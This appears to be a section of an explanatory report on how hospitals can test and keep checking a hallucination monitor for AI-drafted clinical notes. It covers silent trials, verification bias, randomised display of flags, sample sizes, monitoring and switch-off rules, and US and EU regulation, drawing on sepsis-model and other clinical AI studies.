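A hospital can't assume that a monitor will do as well on the hospital's notes as it did in a published study, because the patients, staff and summarising model are different. The hospital can test the monitor in stages, first running it without showing anyone the flags. If the flags are good enough, the hospital shows them in a random half of cases, or to a random half of reviewers, and compares the results. It then keeps checking the monitor for as long as it is in use.

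### Running the monitor silently

In a silent trial, software processes current patients' cases as they arrive, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model had an AUROC of 0.90 in development and 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the model scored 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of patients.

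The test should cover the cases in which staff would use the monitor, since easy cases can hide poor performance on hard ones. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test of a sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. About two thirds of the visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. The overall AUROC also depended on the definition of sepsis, ranging from 0.85 to 0.94 under three standard definitions.

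Testing a monitor also requires someone to work out the right answers. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes a language-model system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in patients' notes. During a three-month silent phase, the system processed 884 new notes, which people also labelled. An oncologist and a research assistant both labelled the first 102 and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.91 for whether a side effect was present), so the assistant labelled the rest alone. A hospital testing a hallucination monitor could save specialists' time in the same way.

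The labellers shouldn't see the flags, because these could influence their judgment. They also need a way to alert the treating doctor if they find a dangerous error in a current patient's record. Hospitals have to settle many such details themselves. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a global review found that researchers run silent trials in very different ways and have no clear guidelines to follow.

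### Labelling outputs without flags

Labeling only the flagged outputs, where most of the errors should be, lets testers measure precision but not sensitivity, because they don't know how many errors the monitor missed. Researchers who study medical tests call this problem verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that checking only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is.

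Checking only the notes a monitor flags can't show what share of the errors it catches. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 notes, and clinicians find that 400 of the flags are right. If the other 9,000 notes contain no errors, the monitor has caught everything, but if 5% of them contain an error, it has missed 450 and caught fewer than half.

The hospital therefore has to label a random sample of unflagged notes. If a share p of all unflagged notes contain an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if the hospital finds no errors in n notes, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 300 notes, the limit is 1%. The table shows what different results would imply for the example.

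| Errors in 300 unflagged notes | Upper limit on the error rate | Estimated sensitivity | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 100% | 82% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 93% | 74% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 82% | 63% |

Even if the sample contains no errors, the 9,000 notes could still contain 90 missed ones. The hospital can choose a sample size based on the sensitivity it needs. For a sensitivity of at least 90%, the monitor can miss no more than about 44 errors, or 0.5% of the unflagged notes. To show this, the hospital would have to check about 610 notes and find no errors, or check more if it finds any. The notes should come from many patients and authors, because 300 sentences from ten notes are much weaker evidence than 300 sentences from different notes.

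The rule also helps in reading published claims. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found no hallucinations in 135 letters asking insurers to approve a treatment. The true rate could still be as high as 2.2%, and that limit applies only to letters like these, in which the prompt supplied all the facts. It also assumes that the checkers would have noticed any error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search was whenever a study reports no harmful events.

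Statistical methods can correct for verification bias if some unflagged cases have labels. However, the simulation study *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found that they don't work well when there are few missed cases, as there would be with a good monitor. A hospital can get more from the same number of labels by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where missed errors are probably more common, and then weighting the results to match all unflagged notes. It still needs to label some notes with very low scores, because a detector can give a very low score to a note that contains an error.

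### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model in 2018 that gives every patient a sepsis score, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found 0.63.

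The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. That is better than chance, since alerts on a random 18% of patients would have missed 82%. But only 12% of the alerts were right, and many of those were for patients doctors were already treating. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

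Much of the gap came from the labels. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when clinicians acted. The model could therefore score well by recognising sepsis that doctors had already spotted. The Michigan team excluded scores produced after doctors had intervened. A developer of hallucination monitors would make a similar mistake by counting a sentence as wrong only if a reviewer had changed it, because errors nobody noticed would then count as correct.

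Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems. The new version beat the old one at all four, but its results varied widely between them. For each site, the table uses the score cutoff at which the model caught 60% of cases.

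| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth.

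The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%. A hallucination monitor may have similar gaps, such as notes too long for it to process, and a silent trial should count errors in those gaps as missed.

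In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations still used the first version, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

### Randomising who sees the flags

A silent trial measures how often flags are right but not what reviewers do with them. To measure that, the hospital has to run the monitor on every case and randomly choose which flags to show. Comparing notes from before and after the launch would give weaker evidence, as the non-randomised studies of kidney alerts did.

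Randomising by case means that the software randomly shows or hides its flags for each note. The same reviewers then work with and without flags, so differences between reviewers largely cancel out. Hospital record systems can already do something similar. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt University that runs in the background and assigns patients with a certain blood test result to one of two groups.

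The drawback is that flags on one note can affect how a reviewer reads the next. She may learn which errors to look for, which makes the flags seem less useful than they are. She may also mistake a note with hidden flags for a clean one and check it less carefully, which makes the flags seem more useful than they are. Labeling those notes "monitor off", for example, would reduce the second problem.

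Randomising by clinician avoids most of this, but it needs more cases because each clinician's notes resemble one another. If each clinician handles m cases and ρ is the correlation between cases from the same clinician, the sample has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 100 notes per clinician and a correlation of only 0.02, that factor is about 3. Spillover between the groups can increase the number of cases needed by less than this. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination* found that in mental health trials, typically about one in eight patients in the control group received the treatment being tested. If that happened with flags, the measured effect would shrink by an eighth, and the hospital would need about 31% more cases to detect it (1/0.875² ≈ 1.31).

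Groups of clinicians can also differ before a test begins. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, randomised medical practices in New York to different wordings of an alert about helping patients stop smoking. Practices that saw a message about the extra income from counselling acted on 27% of alerts, compared with 21% for a message about quality of care. But the same groups had acted on 26% and 21% of alerts before the messages changed. The wording made no significant difference after adjustment for the practices.

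Randomising by case therefore suits a short test of whether a flag helps with the note in front of the reviewer. Randomising by clinician is better when the monitor comes with training, or when the hospital also wants to know whether people tire of the flags, become less careful or learn from them over several months. Agweyu and colleagues randomised by clinician in the Penda trial because officers couldn't realistically switch between working with and without AI Consult. Even so, 306 of the patients were treated by officers from both groups, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison group access to the tool. A hospital should therefore log who saw the flags as well as who was supposed to.

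### Finding the step where the benefit is lost

Suppose a hospital hides the monitor's flags on a randomly chosen half of 4,000 AI-drafted notes. About 5% of the notes contain an error that could cause serious harm, close to the 5.3% (19 of 356) in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The table lists what to measure and how, with invented results. For simplicity, clinicians who don't know which notes had visible flags have labelled all 4,000, though a real hospital would label only a sample of the unflagged ones.

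| What to measure | How | Flags shown | Flags hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious error | Clinicians' labels | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that the monitor flagged | Monitor's log | 80 | 80 |
| Flags that the reviewer saw | Display log | 76 | none |
| Flags that she investigated | Log of sources opened | 30 | none |
| Flagged errors that she changed | Draft compared with final note | 27 | 14 |
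| Changes that were right | Clinicians' labels | 24 | 12 |
| Unflagged errors that she corrected | Draft, final note and labels | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct passages that she spoiled | Draft, final note and labels | 9 | 4 |
| Average review time per note | Software log | 3.4 minutes | 3.1 minutes |

Reviewers corrected 24 of the 80 flagged errors (30%) when they could see the flags, and would have corrected about 12 (15%) without them. Those percentages are r₁ and r₀ in the break-even formula. Across all errors, flagged or not, the flags led to 11 more corrections, but they also led to 5 more spoiled passages. They added 10 hours of work, or about 55 minutes per extra correction.

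Most of the benefit is lost after reviewers see a flag, because they investigate only 30 of 76. A perfect detector would flag the other 20 errors, but at the same response rate reviewers would correct only 30 errors instead of 26. If they investigated 60 flags and did equally well on them, they would correct about 50. The hospital should therefore make checking easier, for example by showing the source passage beside the flag, before it pays for a better detector. If reviewers had investigated most of the flags but made the wrong changes, the hospital would need clearer sources or more specialised reviewers instead.

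The logs are imperfect because a flag can appear on the screen without anyone reading it, and a doctor who remembers the ultrasound may correct the valve grade without opening the report. But without logs, nobody can work out at which step the benefit was lost. In *CARE*'s reader study, clinicians highlighted 52% of the source sentences that the software had flagged as omissions. The software didn't record whether they accepted or rejected each flag, and no clinician rated the edited summaries, so we can't separate the flags that readers ignored from those they considered and dismissed.

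### Why patient outcomes are often out of reach

The difference in the example, 26 corrections against 15, could still be due to chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d between two shares that average p, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

For corrections, p is 20.5% and d is 11 percentage points, so each group needs about 215 notes with serious errors. At a 5% error rate, that means about 8,600 notes in total.

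Suppose one in ten uncorrected serious errors harms a patient. The flags would reduce harm from 0.425% to 0.37% of notes, and the hospital would need about 420,000 notes to detect the difference. Randomising by clinician would increase that number, as would harm from other causes.

The Penda trial was also too small to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospitalisations. Simulations run afterwards suggested that this would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. Agweyu and colleagues warn that finding no difference in rare harms doesn't show that a tool is safe. By the rule of three, if a monitor harmed none of 5,000 patients, the true rate of harm could still be 1 in 1,700.

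Hospitals will usually have to rely on intermediate measures. According to *AI as an intervention*, researchers should justify these measures by their connection to the outcome that matters. For a monitor, the best measure is the number of serious errors reviewers correct minus the number they introduce. This can stand in for patient benefit if the errors would otherwise have affected treatment. It can't show how often that would have happened, or whether patients were better off as a result. The kidney alerts, for example, changed what doctors did without helping patients.

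Measures further from the patient are weaker evidence that a monitor helps. After the New York team redesigned a flu vaccination alert, nurses received 8 alerts per patient per day instead of 23, but the hospital's vaccination rate did not rise (90.8% before and 87.7% after, in different seasons). Reviewers' opinions can also mislead, since the Nigerian health workers nearly always thought the feedback had helped. Acceptance rates, satisfaction and note length can help find problems with a monitor, but they aren't evidence that patients benefit.

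### Keeping the monitor accurate

Test results apply to one combination of monitor, summarising model, prompt and patients. If any of these changes, the hospital should run the monitor silently again and recalibrate it, because any guarantee tied to the old threshold no longer holds. Vendors can update a model without the hospital knowing, so the contract should require advance notice.

Gradual changes are harder to spot. Tracking the share of outputs flagged each week requires no labels, and a sudden rise or fall is a reason to investigate. But a steady rate doesn't prove that nothing has changed, so clinicians should also label a fresh sample of flagged and unflagged outputs at regular intervals.

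Flags can distort these checks by changing what reviewers do. Wong and colleagues point out that a sepsis alert may prompt doctors to order antibiotics and cultures, which help the patient meet the definition of sepsis and make the alert look right. Similarly, if a hospital treats every edited sentence as an error, a mistaken flag that persuades a doctor to change a correct sentence will count as a success. The hospital can avoid this by having labellers compare the original draft with the source without seeing the flags or edits.

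The hospital should decide what would make it retune the monitor or switch it off before anyone has a reason to defend it. Austrian and colleagues set their safety measures before each version of an alert went live. The rules could look like this for a monitor with an expected precision of 40% and a break-even precision of 23%:

| What happens | What the hospital does |
|---|---|
| The model, the prompt or the monitor changes | Hide the flags until a new silent test is complete |
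| The weekly share of flagged outputs leaves its usual range | Label a new sample |
| 30 or fewer of 100 sampled flags are right | Recalibrate and choose a new threshold |
| Precision stays below 23% after that | Switch the monitor off |
| Errors in unflagged outputs exceed the agreed limit | Warn reviewers and lower the threshold, or switch the monitor off |
| Flags lead to more serious errors than they correct | Switch the monitor off immediately |

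If the true precision is still 40%, a sample of 100 flags will contain 30 or fewer correct ones about 2.5% of the time. With monthly samples, this would trigger about one unnecessary recalibration every three years. A higher limit would detect a decline sooner but cause more false alarms.

One named person should have the authority to switch the monitor off. The screen should show when it is off, so that nobody mistakes the lack of flags for a clean result. There is little evidence on how well hospitals do any of this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring models but few studies of how organisations monitor, change or retire them.

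### What the law requires

In the United States, the first question is whether a monitor is a medical device. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely mainly on it. A monitor that shows the relevant line of the patient's record is therefore more likely to be exempt than one that shows only a score, though this also depends on the monitor's purpose. Software that analyses medical images isn't exempt.

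If the monitor is a device, hospitals must report deaths that it may have caused or contributed to within ten working days, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to pass these reports to the FDA. Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, which lets them retrain a model within agreed limits without a new application. The FDA has no general rule that a person must check every AI output.

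The European Union's AI Act is more explicit about human oversight. It treats medical software as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. Under Article 14, developers must design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, monitor how the systems work, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Developers must also monitor performance after release and report serious incidents. The Act originally applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, so hospitals should check which date now applies.

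Neither set of rules specifies a minimum sensitivity for a hallucination monitor or requires anyone to label unflagged outputs. Authorisation doesn't prove benefit either. An analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA found that researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness (HealthDay, 2026). When no law requires American hospitals to report an AI error, they can still report it to ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that opened its reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).
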